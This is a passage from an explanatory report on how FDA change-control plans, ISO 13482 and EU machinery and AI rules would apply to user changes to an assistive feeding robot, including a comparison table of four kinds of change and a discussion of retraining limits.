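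Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) are for devices that need the FDA's permission before sale. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* describes them as a way to avoid a new submission for each significant change. If a feeding robot were exempt from review, its manufacturer would have no application to attach a plan to.

For a device that needs FDA review, choosing a speed within the authorized range is ordinary use, so it should not require a plan. Saving a new object location is probably ordinary use too, if FDA has reviewed the memory function. Recording a new demonstration could be either ordinary use or a change in how the device works. A manufacturer could reduce this uncertainty by stating in its application what caregivers may record and how the software checks it.

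### ISO 13482

ISO 13482 is an international safety standard for personal care robots. The 2014 edition covers robots that fetch things, help people move, or carry people. In June 2026, a second edition, which extends the standard to service robots in general, was a final draft awaiting approval. The 2014 edition remains current until ISO publishes the new one.

ISO's public summary of the new edition mentions physical contact between robots and people and functional safety (whether protective functions work when needed), but not user-adjustable settings. A new speed, a new demonstration or a fine-tuned network can each change how a robot touches someone, so a manufacturer would have to consider the contact requirements for all three. A new object location would usually matter less, unless it leads the arm past a person.

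The standard is not intended for medical applications, according to Genorma's *prEN ISO 13482*, so a feeding arm sold as a medical device would need other standards. Genorma also lists the Machinery Regulation as related legislation. Following a standard can help a manufacturer show compliance with the regulation only if the EU has officially recognized the standard for that purpose.

### The four changes compared

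This is how the three sets of legal rules would probably apply. Every entry is an inference:

| Change | Machinery Regulation | AI Act, for a high-risk medical device | FDA, for a device that needs review |
|---|---|---|---|
| New speed within range | Not substantial, but no speed in the range may create a hazard | No new assessment if the first one covered the range | Ordinary use |
| New object location | Not substantial if the manufacturer planned the memory. The robot may have to stay in its defined space | No new assessment if the first one covered the memory | Ordinary use if FDA reviewed the memory |
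| New stored demonstration | Unsettled: planning for recordings may not cover each recording | Unsettled for the same reason | Unsettled: ordinary use or a change to the device |
| Fine-tuned network | Not substantial if planned. Otherwise it depends on the risk and on whether new protection is necessary | No new assessment if planned and documented. Otherwise it depends on the effect on compliance or purpose | A significant change needs a new submission unless an authorized plan covers it |

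### Retraining within declared limits

These rules weaken one argument for keeping the weights frozen. A retrained robot may need no more new paperwork than one with a new speed setting if the manufacturer can declare its retraining limits and tests in advance. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) suggests such plans may be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve. People with progressive illnesses might benefit most, because the manufacturer could plan for several rounds of retraining as their movement changes.

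Limits on retraining are harder to write than limits on settings. A plan can list every speed a user can choose (low, medium or high), but you can't tell much about how the robot will move from a limit on how many weights may change, as Tcheng and Zhu's small adapter showed. A useful plan therefore has to limit the robot's behavior. Even if the plan removes the need for a new application, someone still has to test each new network against those limits, with thousands of trials if the failures in question are rare.

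Keeping the weights frozen does not guarantee easier approval either, because a free-text note that rewords a VLA's instructions can have effects the manufacturer did not describe in advance. An adapter with adjustable strength, like the one for carrying objects higher, might be easier to assess if the manufacturer had trained and tested it before sale.
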